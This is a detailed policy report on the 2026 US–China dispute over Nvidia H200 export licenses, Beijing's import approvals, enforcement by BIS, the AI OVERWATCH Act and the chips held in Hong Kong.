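That is about a third of 500,000 chips, the average of CNAS's two forecasts for 2026, so buyers could probably have met the condition. It might not have helped Huawei much, because if IFP was right that Huawei would sell every chip it made anyway, the ratio would mostly have changed which companies got them. Reuters and Bloomberg both described the conditions as unsettled that month, so 70:30 may have been a proposal rather than a final decision.

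On January 29 Huang denied any approval, calling the Reuters story "fake news". He said that Beijing was still deciding and that Nvidia had received no formal purchase orders (Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia H200 China sales await Beijing nod* (2026)). But the *Wall Street Journal* had also reported permits for Alibaba and ByteDance, according to 德正's Deutsche Welle article *黄仁勋对H200中国订单获批表示乐观* (2026).

Huang's wording makes the accounts seem harder to reconcile than they are. Beijing gave the approvals to Chinese companies and was not obliged to tell Nvidia. Three weeks earlier, Huang had said he expected no announcement from Beijing and would know of its approval only when purchase orders arrived (The Standard's *Nvidia CEO says purchase orders not formal declaration will signal Chinese approval*). By that test, the lack of orders meant that Beijing had not given its approval. Reuters itself had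 quoted a fifth source who said customers were not yet turning the approvals into purchase orders.

### What the two million orders were

On December 31 Reuters reported that Chinese companies had "placed orders" for more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, including about 100,000 GH200s, which combine a Hopper chip with an Nvidia central processor. But a month later Huang said he had no formal orders, and on February 3 the *Financial Times* reported that customers were waiting to order until they knew about licenses and conditions.

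The word "order" covered different degrees of commitment. In an inquiry, a customer asks about price and supply without committing to buy. A provisional order names a quantity so the supplier can plan production, but it depends on later events, and the customer can usually withdraw. A firm purchase order commits the customer to buy a set number of chips at a set price, and the supplier to deliver them.

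ByteDance and Alibaba made inquiries in the week of Trump's announcement. The orders for 2 million chips reported at the end of the month are best understood as provisional. Nvidia told clients that it hoped to ship the first chips by mid-February, but a person familiar with its delivery plan said the plan was entirely "contingent on government approval" (Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*).

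| Number of H200s | What the number described | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 million | "Orders" for 2026 reported by Reuters in December | Provisional |
| More than 1 million | Orders Nvidia expected, according to the *Financial Times* | Forecast |
| More than 400,000 | What Alibaba and ByteDance were ready to order, at over 200,000 each (The Decoder) | Intention |
| More than 400,000 | Purchases by three companies that Beijing approved in late January (Reuters) | Permission, with conditions undecided |
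| 40,000 to 80,000 | First shipments planned for mid-February (Reuters) | Plan |
| None | Formal purchase orders by January 29, according to Huang (Focus Taiwan) | Firm |

The 2 million figure probably overstated what companies would have bought. At $27,000 each, the chips would have cost $54 billion (about 375 billion yuan), more than Huang's $50 billion estimate for China's whole data-center market in 2025. ByteDance, one of the largest buyers, reportedly planned to spend 100 billion yuan on all Nvidia chips in 2026. Customers were also worried about supply, and buyers who expect a shortage often ask for more than they need, hoping to get a larger share. Nvidia could not have filled such orders under the January rule's cap, which was about 850,000 H200s based on CNAS's estimates.

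There was real demand behind the figure, however. In December, unofficial sellers were charging over 1.75 million yuan for a module, about 17 percent more than Nvidia's planned price. In February, Lahiri reported a premium of 50 percent. If the two figures are comparable, buyers were paying more for H200s on the black market in the same weeks that they sent Nvidia no firm orders, which is hard to explain by a lack of interest in the chip. Huang confirmed only on March 17 that purchase orders had arrived, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026).

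### Payment in advance

Nvidia's reported payment terms gave customers another reason to wait. Two people told Reuters that Nvidia wanted customers to pay in full when they ordered, with no right to cancel, get a refund or change the configuration (Reuters' *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*). In special cases, a customer could offer commercial insurance or pledge assets instead of paying cash. Nvidia had asked Chinese customers to pay in advance before, but had sometimes accepted a deposit instead of the full amount.

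On such terms, a company that wanted 200,000 chips would pay $5.4 billion before knowing whether Beijing would let them in. If customs rejected them, the company could not simply send them to its own data center in Malaysia, because the January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad. With a hypothetical 20 percent deposit, the company would risk $1.08 billion and Nvidia would bear the rest.

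A buyer could compare these terms with the black market. Paying 1.5 million yuan for an uncertain module is as good as paying 1.75 million for a certain one only if the chance of delivery is at least 86 percent:

1.5 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 0.86

Few buyers could have been that confident in January. The comparison matters more for a small buyer than for ByteDance, because the black market could not have supplied hundreds of thousands of chips. But a large buyer also had good reason to wait, since a few weeks' delay would harm it far less than losing the whole payment.

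Nvidia also had reason to be cautious, having already taken a $4.5 billion charge on the H20. It had 700,000 chips in stock, so filling orders for 2 million would have meant making 1.3 million more, worth about $35 billion at the Chinese price. Nvidia would have had to commit to much of that production before Beijing decided.

Nvidia denied the report on January 13. A spokesperson said the company did not require upfront payment and "would never require customers to pay for products they do not receive" (Lee and Mo (2026), in *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips*). The quoted statement does not rule out taking money early and returning it if the chips never arrive, but it contradicts the sources' claim that buyers could get no refund. The Decoder also mentions reports that some Chinese server makers had placed non-refundable orders, which Nvidia disputed. If Nvidia's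 account is right, the two governments had more to do with the missing orders than payment terms did.

### Washington's share and Beijing's

For most of January, Beijing's instructions are enough to explain why no firm orders came. The government had told companies to pause, and then to buy only when necessary, so committing billions of dollars would have been reckless even with an American license. At the end of the month, Reuters still called Beijing's hesitation "the main barrier to shipments".

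Washington's part in the delay grew once Beijing let the largest companies discuss quantities. By then US officials had drafted terms for ByteDance that Nvidia had not accepted, and the State Department was reportedly pressing for additional terms. A buyer could not judge what an H200 was worth to its cloud business without knowing which customers it would have to report to the US government. The *Financial Times* account of customers waiting for licenses is therefore plausible for early February. Still, the Chinese companies' explanation may be incomplete, because they could blame Washington more safely than Beijing.

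The fifth source in the Reuters story of January 28 said that "the licenses were too restrictive". The source most likely meant Beijing's approvals, which the story was about, but could have meant the terms the U.S. government had offered for ByteDance about a week earlier.

Deliveries needed both governments' consent. Even if Beijing had finished its rules in early February, Nvidia would still have had no license. Either obstacle was enough to stop the deliveries, so it makes little sense to divide the blame between them by percentage.

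Chinese customers might have ordered H200s after only one of the two governments had decided whether to allow the sales. The closest thing to a test came in late February, when Washington had approved small amounts for customers in China. *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China* (Ma, 2026) reports that Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, announced the approvals but said that Nvidia had not yet earned anything from them and that she did not know whether China would allow any imports. This suggests that Beijing was the larger obstacle even after Washington had begun to issue licenses, though the evidence is limited because the quantities were small and the approvals recent.

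## The testimony of February 24, 2026 and Nvidia's first small license

On February 24, 2026, the day before Kress announced those first approvals, a Commerce Department official testified to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee about export enforcement. When Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the panel's senior Democrat, asked him about the H200, he answered, "My understanding is that none so far," according to a Reuters story in The Standard.

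The official was David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement at BIS. His staff investigate violations of export controls, while other officials at the bureau decide license applications. The Senate Banking Committee had approved his nomination 13 to 11 along party lines in July 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement* (2025) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had called him "woefully unprepared for this role."

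### None sold or none approved

News reports differ on what Peters was counting. Reuters, which did not quote the question he was answering, took him to mean that Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese customers. Bloomberg's headline, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), also refers to sales, but the article paraphrases Kamlager-Dove's question as how many chips the government had "approved for sale".

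On either reading, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, because it could not legally export them there without a license. It is less certain whether Nvidia already had a license that day.

On its earnings call on February 25 (already the 26th in Beijing), Nvidia said it had a license to export H200s to China. The license required inspection in the United States and payment of a 25 percent duty, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). Those terms correspond to the laboratory test in the January rule and the tariff that came with it. Kress spoke of "small amounts" for "China-based customers" without naming the customers or giving a number. ByteDance and Alibaba had each been ready to order more than 200,000 chips, so the license probably did not cover either company's full order.

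If Peters was talking about sales, the two statements agree. After getting a license, Nvidia still needed a firm purchase order and then had to get the chips through the tariff, the laboratory test and Chinese customs. A company normally records revenue only when the customer takes control of the goods, so Nvidia could have held a license for weeks with no sales to report.

If Peters was talking about approvals, BIS may have issued the license in the day or so between the hearing and the call, or he may not have known about it, since he did not run the licensing side of the bureau and had said only "my understanding". The license totals that Representative Mast published in November don't show which explanation is right, because they combine Nvidia's chips with AMD's. The simplest explanation is that Peters was thinking of completed sales, however Kamlager-Dove worded the question.

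Nvidia left sales to data centers in China out of its revenue forecast for the quarter from late January to late April. This didn't mean it expected to sell nothing, since it had also left out the H20 in August 2025, when it still hoped for large sales. Those sales mostly didn't happen, so its caution about the H200 was sensible. China was still a large market for the company as a whole. Ma puts Nvidia's revenue there at $19.7 billion for the fiscal year that ended on January 25, down from $25 billion the year before.

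### Could BIS police the conditions?

Peters' written testimony is mostly about smuggling, fines and money, and does not mention the H200. It bears on the dispute over license conditions because his staff would have to investigate if a Chinese buyer broke them, and Peters (2026) wrote that "our resources are spread thin."

His unit received $87 million in fiscal year 2025. The administration had asked Congress to raise that by 123 percent, to about $194 million. It had requested a 77 percent increase for BIS as a whole, but the Senate would accept only 23 percent, as the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Bill Huizenga, said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026).

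During questioning, Peters compared the $278 million that BIS had collected in penalties, forfeitures and restitution with funding of about $191 million, according to IANS's *US Warns of AI Chip Smuggling Fueling China's Military AI Ambitions* (2026). The $191 million is presumably the whole bureau's budget, in which case a 23 percent increase comes to $44 million. The enforcement unit alone had wanted another $107 million, so it would get about two fifths of the increase it had sought even if BIS spent all the new money on enforcement. In July the bureau asked for a further 147 percent for the unit, according to a hearing summary by Govly.

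Kamlager-Dove said in her opening remarks that BIS had only 11 officers checking how foreign buyers worldwide used American goods (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). She also said the bureau had stopped its regular training sessions for exporters and had "gutted" the office that coordinates with foreign governments. She was a critic of the administration, but Peters also wanted more officers overseas. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Kamlager-Dove's bill to add them.

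Lawmakers asked Peters whether China was delaying these checks. He said he had "not yet seen evidence" of requests being blocked for long periods, but agreed that a delay of a year would be unreasonable. A visit might confirm that ByteDance still had its H200s, but it would reveal little about who was renting them, which was largely what the government's draft conditions for ByteDance covered.

Peters also thought the penalties were too low. For each violation, BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. He contrasted this with about $1.2 million under the rules for arms exports. That comparison matters only for small sales, because at $27,000 a chip, twice the value of 23 H200s is more than $1.2 million.

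The multiple of the transaction's value matters more. Suppose a smuggler resells H200s at the 50 percent premium reported in February. With a fine of twice the chips' original price, smuggling stops paying once the chance of being caught exceeds 25 percent:

0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25

Peters suggested that penalties might start at four times the value, which would lower that to 12.5 percent. The calculation leaves out prison sentences and seized chips, and it assumes that BIS can collect the fine, which would be difficult if the smuggler or cloud customer is inside China.

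He also warned against penalties that would discourage companies from reporting their own violations. Such penalties would be a problem for the H200, because Nvidia and its buyers would have most of the evidence of broken license conditions. BIS could still make good use of its power to withhold the next license. Heavy fines would be more useful against smugglers, who would not apply for a license.

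Reuters had just reported that DeepSeek trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not legally buy. "Yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on," Peters told Huizenga when asked about the report. Beijing had cleared DeepSeek to buy H200s, so at least one approved buyer had reportedly used better chips while the legal sales were stalled.

The government had good reason to prefer conditions it could check before the chips left the United States, because BIS had few people to verify anything afterwards.

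### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Some lawmakers wanted a say before BIS issued the licenses. Mast and six other Republicans had introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act ten days after Trump's announcement, according to the U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2025).

The bill sets two thresholds of chip performance. Exporters would need a license to send chips above the lower threshold to China and other "countries of concern", and could not send them chips above the higher one. The H200 falls between the two, and Blackwell chips are above both. Under the version that Mast introduced, BIS would have to send Congress the license file, including the chip's specifications, the end users and the conditions, at least 30 days before approving a sale, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. Existing licenses, including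 Nvidia's small first one, would end when the bill became law.

Congress could stop a license by passing a joint resolution, as it can with arms sales. This power is limited because the president would normally support a sale that the executive branch was about to approve, and could veto the resolution. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

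In practice, the bill would therefore mainly delay licenses and give Congress information about them. If it had been law, BIS would have had to notify Congress by January 26 to issue a license by February 25. Lawmakers would also have seen the terms of each sale beforehand. Mast instead had to use a separate legal authority to publish license information months after BIS had issued the licenses.

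The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on January 21 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The government offered the ByteDance license on about the same day. The two opponents, Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, did not explain their votes at the meeting.

The large majority who backed the bill disagreed about the H200 itself. Mast opposed selling it to China, and in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) he called Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies". But the same statement presents the bill as putting the security requirements of Commerce's H200 rule into law. Meeks wanted to ban the sales outright. He supported the bill because it would delay them and let Congress review them, and because he expected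 it to stop Blackwell sales for at least two years. The committee then voted along party lines to reject a Democratic amendment declaring that selling H200s to China endangers national security.

David Sacks, the White House adviser who had defended the sales, opposed the bill. He endorsed a claim on X that it "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China." The claim has some merit, since a president who cannot offer Blackwell chips has less to trade. But a ban could also have helped H200 sales. Some analysts thought Beijing was holding back its approval in the hope of bigger concessions on technology, and it would gain less by waiting if Trump could not grant them.

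Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted present, objected to the procedure. "Congress is not a good regulator," he said, and suggested moving the review to the start of an application so that it would not hold up production. That seems sensible, since the other departments already have 30 days to make their recommendations and Congress could use the same month. But Congress would then see the application before officials had settled the conditions, and the dispute in the ByteDance case was mainly about the conditions.

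### The defense bill

In April three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a Senate version, *S. 4456* (U.S. Congress, 2026). In July its lead sponsor, Republican Jim Banks, got it into the Senate's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not pass alone.

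Under the January rule, the exporter certifies that its sales meet the conditions, while under the Senate version the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports would not reduce American supply, break the limits on users or help unauthorized parties gain remote access. Commerce also could not give blanket approvals, according to Banks's press release, carried in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

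Requiring the department to certify that a license would not help unauthorized users reach the chips could restrict H200 sales more than the joint resolution would. Lutnick declined to vouch for Chinese companies' compliance when a senator asked him in February. The department might refuse the license, or it might sign the certification without much evidence. The second outcome is quite plausible because the bureau has only 11 officers abroad.

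Supporters, including FDD Action (2026), argued that American customers should not have to wait in line behind buyers in China. FDD Action is the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favors tough policies on China. Banks had won Senate approval in 2025 for an earlier bill on the same principle, the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that in September 2026 both companies were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the new chip measures too. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argued that the measures would harm the American chip industry and did not belong in a defense bill. Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow,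 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. He approved them on December 3, shortly before his committee questioned Huang about smuggling. Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

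Leaders of both chambers had by then agreed to include three bills in the final package, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad.
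- The Chip Security Act, which Huizenga sponsored in the House, would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. Inventory monitoring would be the useful part for H200s, since Nvidia's location software appears to work only on Blackwell chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the foreign machines that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips.

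In early December Congress had not yet passed the package, and negotiators were expected to release the text within days. The AI OVERWATCH Act would still let Commerce license the H200 case by case, although Nvidia had by then stopped shipping the chip to China.

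## Licenses for about ten buyers and the first deliveries, March to August 2026

On March 17, 2026, three weeks after Nvidia announced its small first license, Jensen Huang said the company had received purchase orders for the H200 and was restarting production for China. In January he had said that orders were the only sign of Beijing's approval he expected to see. They proved to be a poor sign, since two months later Nvidia still had not delivered any chips on those orders.

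The restart was also a change of direction for Nvidia, which had reportedly moved H200 manufacturing capacity to its Rubin chips only weeks before.

### Who could buy, and how many

In mid-May Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. The computer maker Lenovo and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn had licenses as distributors, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Each buyer could take up to 75,000 chips, directly from Nvidia or through an intermediary, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 a chip, a full order would cost about $2 billion.

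The license records that Representative Mast released in November support the figure of 75,000. The tables date from May 11 and label the transactions "Approved, not shipped". EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists these approvals:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
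| Baidu (internet search) | 43,000 | |
| BYD (cars) | 4,000 | |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | | 75,000 |
| Total | 272,000 | 300,000 |

AMD's licenses for ByteDance and Tencent named subsidiaries of the two companies. That is why some reports, including Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), give Tencent 150,000 chips instead of 75,000.

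BIS approved 879,868 chips in all, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), so about 308,000 were approved for buyers or distributors outside this table. The total was about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had requested. ByteDance and Alibaba had each been ready to order more than 200,000 H200s in January, so the US licenses would have limited them to less than half of what they wanted even if Beijing had not objected.

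The Nvidia approvals fit under the January rule's cap. Subtracting the 300,000 AMD chips in the table from the total leaves at most 580,000 for Nvidia, well below the ceiling of 850,000 that follows from CNAS's sales estimates. For AMD, CNAS's sales assumptions imply a ceiling of only about 31,000 MI325X chips, but the four AMD licenses in the table allow almost ten times as many. AMD may have sold far more of these chips to Americans than CNAS assumed, some licenses may have covered a different AMD chip, or BIS may not have held AMD to the cap.

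Nvidia could probably have filled all its licenses from existing stock, which in December reportedly included about 600,000 ordinary H200s. Its restart of production in March therefore suggests that it expected more licenses. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) quotes McGuire's objection that any deal to sell more chips to China "means fewer Nvidia chips for U.S. firms". His objection applies much more to new production than to chips already in stock.

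Mast's committee emphasized that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. According to Inquisitr, Bloomberg Law found that the Pentagon added some of the approved recipients only after BIS had cleared their licenses. The timing weakens the charge that officials ignored the list, though the January rule did not require them to consult it.

### How the dispute over customer checks ended

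ByteDance appears in the May records, which means BIS had approved sales to the company whose license terms Nvidia had not accepted in early February. Commerce normally gets the applicant's response to proposed conditions before it issues a license, so Nvidia had probably accepted some version of the terms by May 11. No public account establishes whether officials first softened the Know Your Customer (KYC) wording or Nvidia dropped its objection.

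Nvidia seems more likely to have negotiated changes to the draft conditions than to have accepted them as written. Under Secretary Kessler had asked Nvidia to present its Chinese customers' edits to several agencies, which suggests he was open to changing the draft. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the customers had also requested New Matrix as a server maker, and Commerce approved it. That approval doesn't show that Commerce relaxed the customer checks, though, and the department has described the final conditions as strict.

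Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, said in his sworn interview that he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China to verify where the H200s it shipped had ended up (Evans 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*). He would almost certainly have known if the final license had required Nvidia to make such checks, so its terms probably left most of the checking to the Chinese buyers, much as the January rule had done. His answer doesn't show what the buyers had to do, which was the part of the KYC condition most likely to have caused the trouble.

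### Why the buyers held back in May

Commerce Secretary Lutnick blamed the lack of deliveries on the Chinese government, which he said was blocking purchases to protect its chip industry and avoid depending on the United States, according to The Decoder. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since the other explanation was that his own department's conditions had made the licenses useless. But Reuters' sources agreed with him on the main point. According to Engadget's summary of their account, the companies pulled back from buying after guidance from the Chinese government.

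The same sources said that changes on the American side had prompted the guidance, but did not make clear what had changed. The 25 percent payment and the detour through the United States are unlikely causes, because both had been in place since January. A change in the license conditions is more plausible, because officials and Chinese companies were exchanging drafts early in the year. If that is right, settling the dispute over customer checks may have satisfied Nvidia while giving Beijing a new reason to object. This is speculation, however, and Beijing had been telling companies to hold back since before any licenses existed.

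Beijing also worried that someone might tamper with the chips or build hidden vulnerabilities into them while they were in the United States, TechRepublic reported. The worry had some basis, because the whole shipment passes through there even if the laboratory tests only a sample.

The detour cannot be the whole reason for Beijing's suspicion. China's cyberspace regulator raised the possibility of backdoors in the H20 in July 2025, months before anyone proposed routing chips through the United States. An American government that wanted a backdoor could also seek one in Nvidia's designs, which come from California regardless of how the finished chips are shipped. The concern may have been sincere, but it also gave Beijing a convenient public reason for a policy that helped Huawei.

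### The Trump–Xi summit

Trump's trip to Beijing in mid-May looked like a chance for him and Xi to resolve whatever was holding up the H200 sales. When Trump announced the H200 decision, he had said Xi welcomed it. Huang was not originally on the delegation, but Trump invited him and reportedly picked him up in Alaska on the way, according to TechRepublic.

In July, almost eight weeks after the summit, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they would be allowed to buy some H200s, but the officials were still working out how many. The Straits Times reported this in *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), citing The Information. Companies would have to state how many chips they wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000.

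In January Beijing had approved, in principle, more than 400,000 chips for just three companies. In July it was considering less than half that number for a longer list of companies. That was also fewer than the 225,000 Nvidia chips that Washington had already licensed for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, so Beijing would have kept sales below what the licenses allowed even if the American conditions had suited everyone.

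The summit may have encouraged Beijing to act, but domestic demand is an equally good explanation. The Straits Times describes the plan as a response to China's great need for AI computing power, limited by concern for domestic chipmakers and cybersecurity. Chinese officials had been weighing these same considerations since December.

Some analysts had thought in January that Beijing was holding out for larger concessions, such as Blackwell chips. The July decision counts against the strongest version of that theory, because Washington still prohibited Blackwell sales to China when Beijing began to give way. But Beijing may have received a less visible concession. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) recounts a June Reuters report that Commerce had held off adding DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies to the Entity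 List as the administration tried to avoid escalating tensions. Commerce had added no Chinese companies to the list since October 2025, so the restraint began long before the summit and the H200 alone cannot explain it.

The pause directly affected the H200 conditions because customer checks rely heavily on that list. A cloud company could rent chips to any of those 100 companies without its checks finding a match. DeepSeek would have become ineligible for H200s if Commerce had listed it. Instead, Chinese officials included it among the companies that could expect to buy some, although it is not among the buyers that EconoTimes lists from the American records.

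### Kessler's testimony of July 14

Kessler gave the first official confirmation that H200s had reached China when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. "Very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial," he said, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. He was referring to "H200s and equivalents", which would also cover AMD's chips, and Quaggin takes the statement to apply to Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

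Kessler gave no number. He said Commerce had sent Congress a confidential list of applications and their status, so lawmakers may have been able to check his description, but the public could not. He had reason to play down the shipments before a committee full of critics. But if he was also pressing his staff for faster approvals, as The Information reported, he had been working to increase the shipments he called "trivial."

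On the day of the hearing, Reuters reported license approvals for three more Chinese companies to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. One was a unit of ZTE, a telecom equipment maker that had pleaded guilty in 2017 to violating American sanctions on Iran. Representative Meeks accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" and weakening existing safeguards. Kessler answered that it was important to enforce the restrictions on companies already on the Entity List.

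The sharpest exchange was about Blackwell chips, which are better than the H200. On May 31 Commerce had issued guidance on a possible loophole through which Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad might have obtained them. Representative Huizenga asked why the guidance let the subsidiaries keep chips they might have acquired through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler said companies that had lacked a license should report the violation themselves, which Huizenga called "unacceptable". A company that already had Blackwells abroad needed the H200 less urgently and could wait while the two governments argued.

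### The August deliveries

On August 19 the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) adds that a few other Chinese technology companies might soon get similar shipments. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Nvidia did not immediately comment. The report is more credible because Kessler had confirmed under questioning a month earlier that deliveries had begun.

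At $27,000 each, 20,000 chips would cost $540 million, and the 25 percent tariff on that value would bring the US government $135 million:

20,000 × $27,000 × 0.25 = $135 million

IAPS had estimated that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion, fifty times the tariff on these deliveries. The deliveries equaled about 5 percent of the 390,000 H200 equivalents that CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. They were useful to the two companies but far too few to test either side's predictions about Huawei's sales or the American lead in computing power.

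Reports disagree about how many chips the companies were allowed to buy. The *Financial Times* put the American allowance at up to 100,000 per company, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, while Reuters and the May license records give 75,000. Combining Nvidia and AMD chips does not explain the higher figure, because that would give ByteDance and Tencent 150,000 each. BIS may have raised the allowance after May, when the published records end, or the newspaper's sources may have been imprecise. The 75,000 figure is better supported for the spring. Neither limit did much to restrict the August deliveries, which used only 10 to 13 percent of each company's allowance.

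James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing was letting the chips in through import licenses granted case by case. Each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. James thinks the chips came too late for Nvidia because Chinese products had taken over the market. That may be true, but sales this small are weak evidence for it, because Beijing's permits limited them regardless of how many H200s the companies wanted.

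### Where the companies could use the chips

The two governments' policies on where the chips could go were hard to satisfy together. The January rule had kept the presumption of denial for license applications covering Chinese companies' data centers abroad, while Beijing wanted most of the chips kept out of the mainland.

Hong Kong offered a way around the conflict. BIS has treated it as part of China for export licensing since December 2020, so a company could use chips there under the new American policy. But Hong Kong has its own customs system, so chips could arrive without a mainland import license.

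| Place of use by a Chinese company | American policy | Chinese policy in August |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Case-by-case review | Small quantities, with an import license |
| Hong Kong | Case-by-case review, as part of China | Most of each company's allowance |
| Data center in Malaysia | Presumption of denial | No mainland import license needed |

CFi.CN writes that some of the processors had to be sent to Hong Kong for use, but does not specify which government required this. The requirement much more likely came from Beijing than from Washington. Beijing controlled entry to the mainland, and Washington had designed its policy for mainland buyers and had no evident reason to prefer Hong Kong.

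Chinese authorities seem to have strongly preferred that companies keep foreign chips outside the mainland, but to have made exceptions for the largest AI companies. In a starker version of the conflict, they told companies to keep all foreign chips for their operations abroad, while the American license required use inside China. A company obeying both could have used its H200s only in Hong Kong, if anywhere. The American requirement follows from the January rule, whether or not the license also stated it. There is little evidence of a general Chinese instruction, however. Engadget, The Decoder and TechRepublic mention none in their accounts of Reuters' May report, and the August import licenses show that Beijing accepted some use on the mainland.

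Hong Kong was a better option legally than practically. A company with an allowance of 75,000 chips that brought 10,000 into the mainland would need to house the other 65,000 elsewhere, and Hong Kong could not supply the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

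## Chips held in Hong Kong and the end of shipments, September to November 2026

In August Chinese companies had to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland, and Hong Kong lacked the electricity to run them. By early November the city held far more chips. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, waiting to go to the mainland (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Beijing had let some in but would not approve large imports.

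At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 a chip, the stock was worth about $16 billion. It was also one and a half times the 390,000 H200 equivalents that CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in all of 2026. Running the chips in Hong Kong was hardly practical, because at their rated maximum of 700 watts each they would draw 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

One of Reuters' sources said several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months. ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly each received the same number by August, so Beijing seems to have kept to batches of that size. Three people said small quantities had also come in through intermediaries and indirect routes, without giving figures.

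These amounts fit Beijing's July plan to approve perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and give Chinese processors priority for inference. The H200's advantage over Chinese chips was greatest in training, so this division protected Huawei with the least loss of performance.

### Prices on the unofficial market

By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Nvidia had planned to charge 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight chips. A server contains other expensive parts, but they would not account for most of the difference between the two prices.

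As in the winter, buyers clearly wanted the chip. If 600,000 H200s were in storage across the border, a lack of American licenses does not explain such prices well. BIS had licensed 75,000 Nvidia chips for ByteDance, which had reportedly brought in around 10,000. Some of the demand on the unofficial market probably came from smaller companies that had no license, and American policy kept those buyers out. But the largest companies needed the Chinese government's permission to use chips that the US had already approved.

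Chinese companies were still trying to buy other Nvidia products. Reuters had reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with American export limits. Their combined list price was over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card. These orders may have been as provisional as the reported orders for 2 million H200s in December 2025, and Beijing had reportedly banned an earlier card of this kind, the RTX 6000D. Even so, they are evidence against James's view that domestic chips had already taken over the Chinese market.

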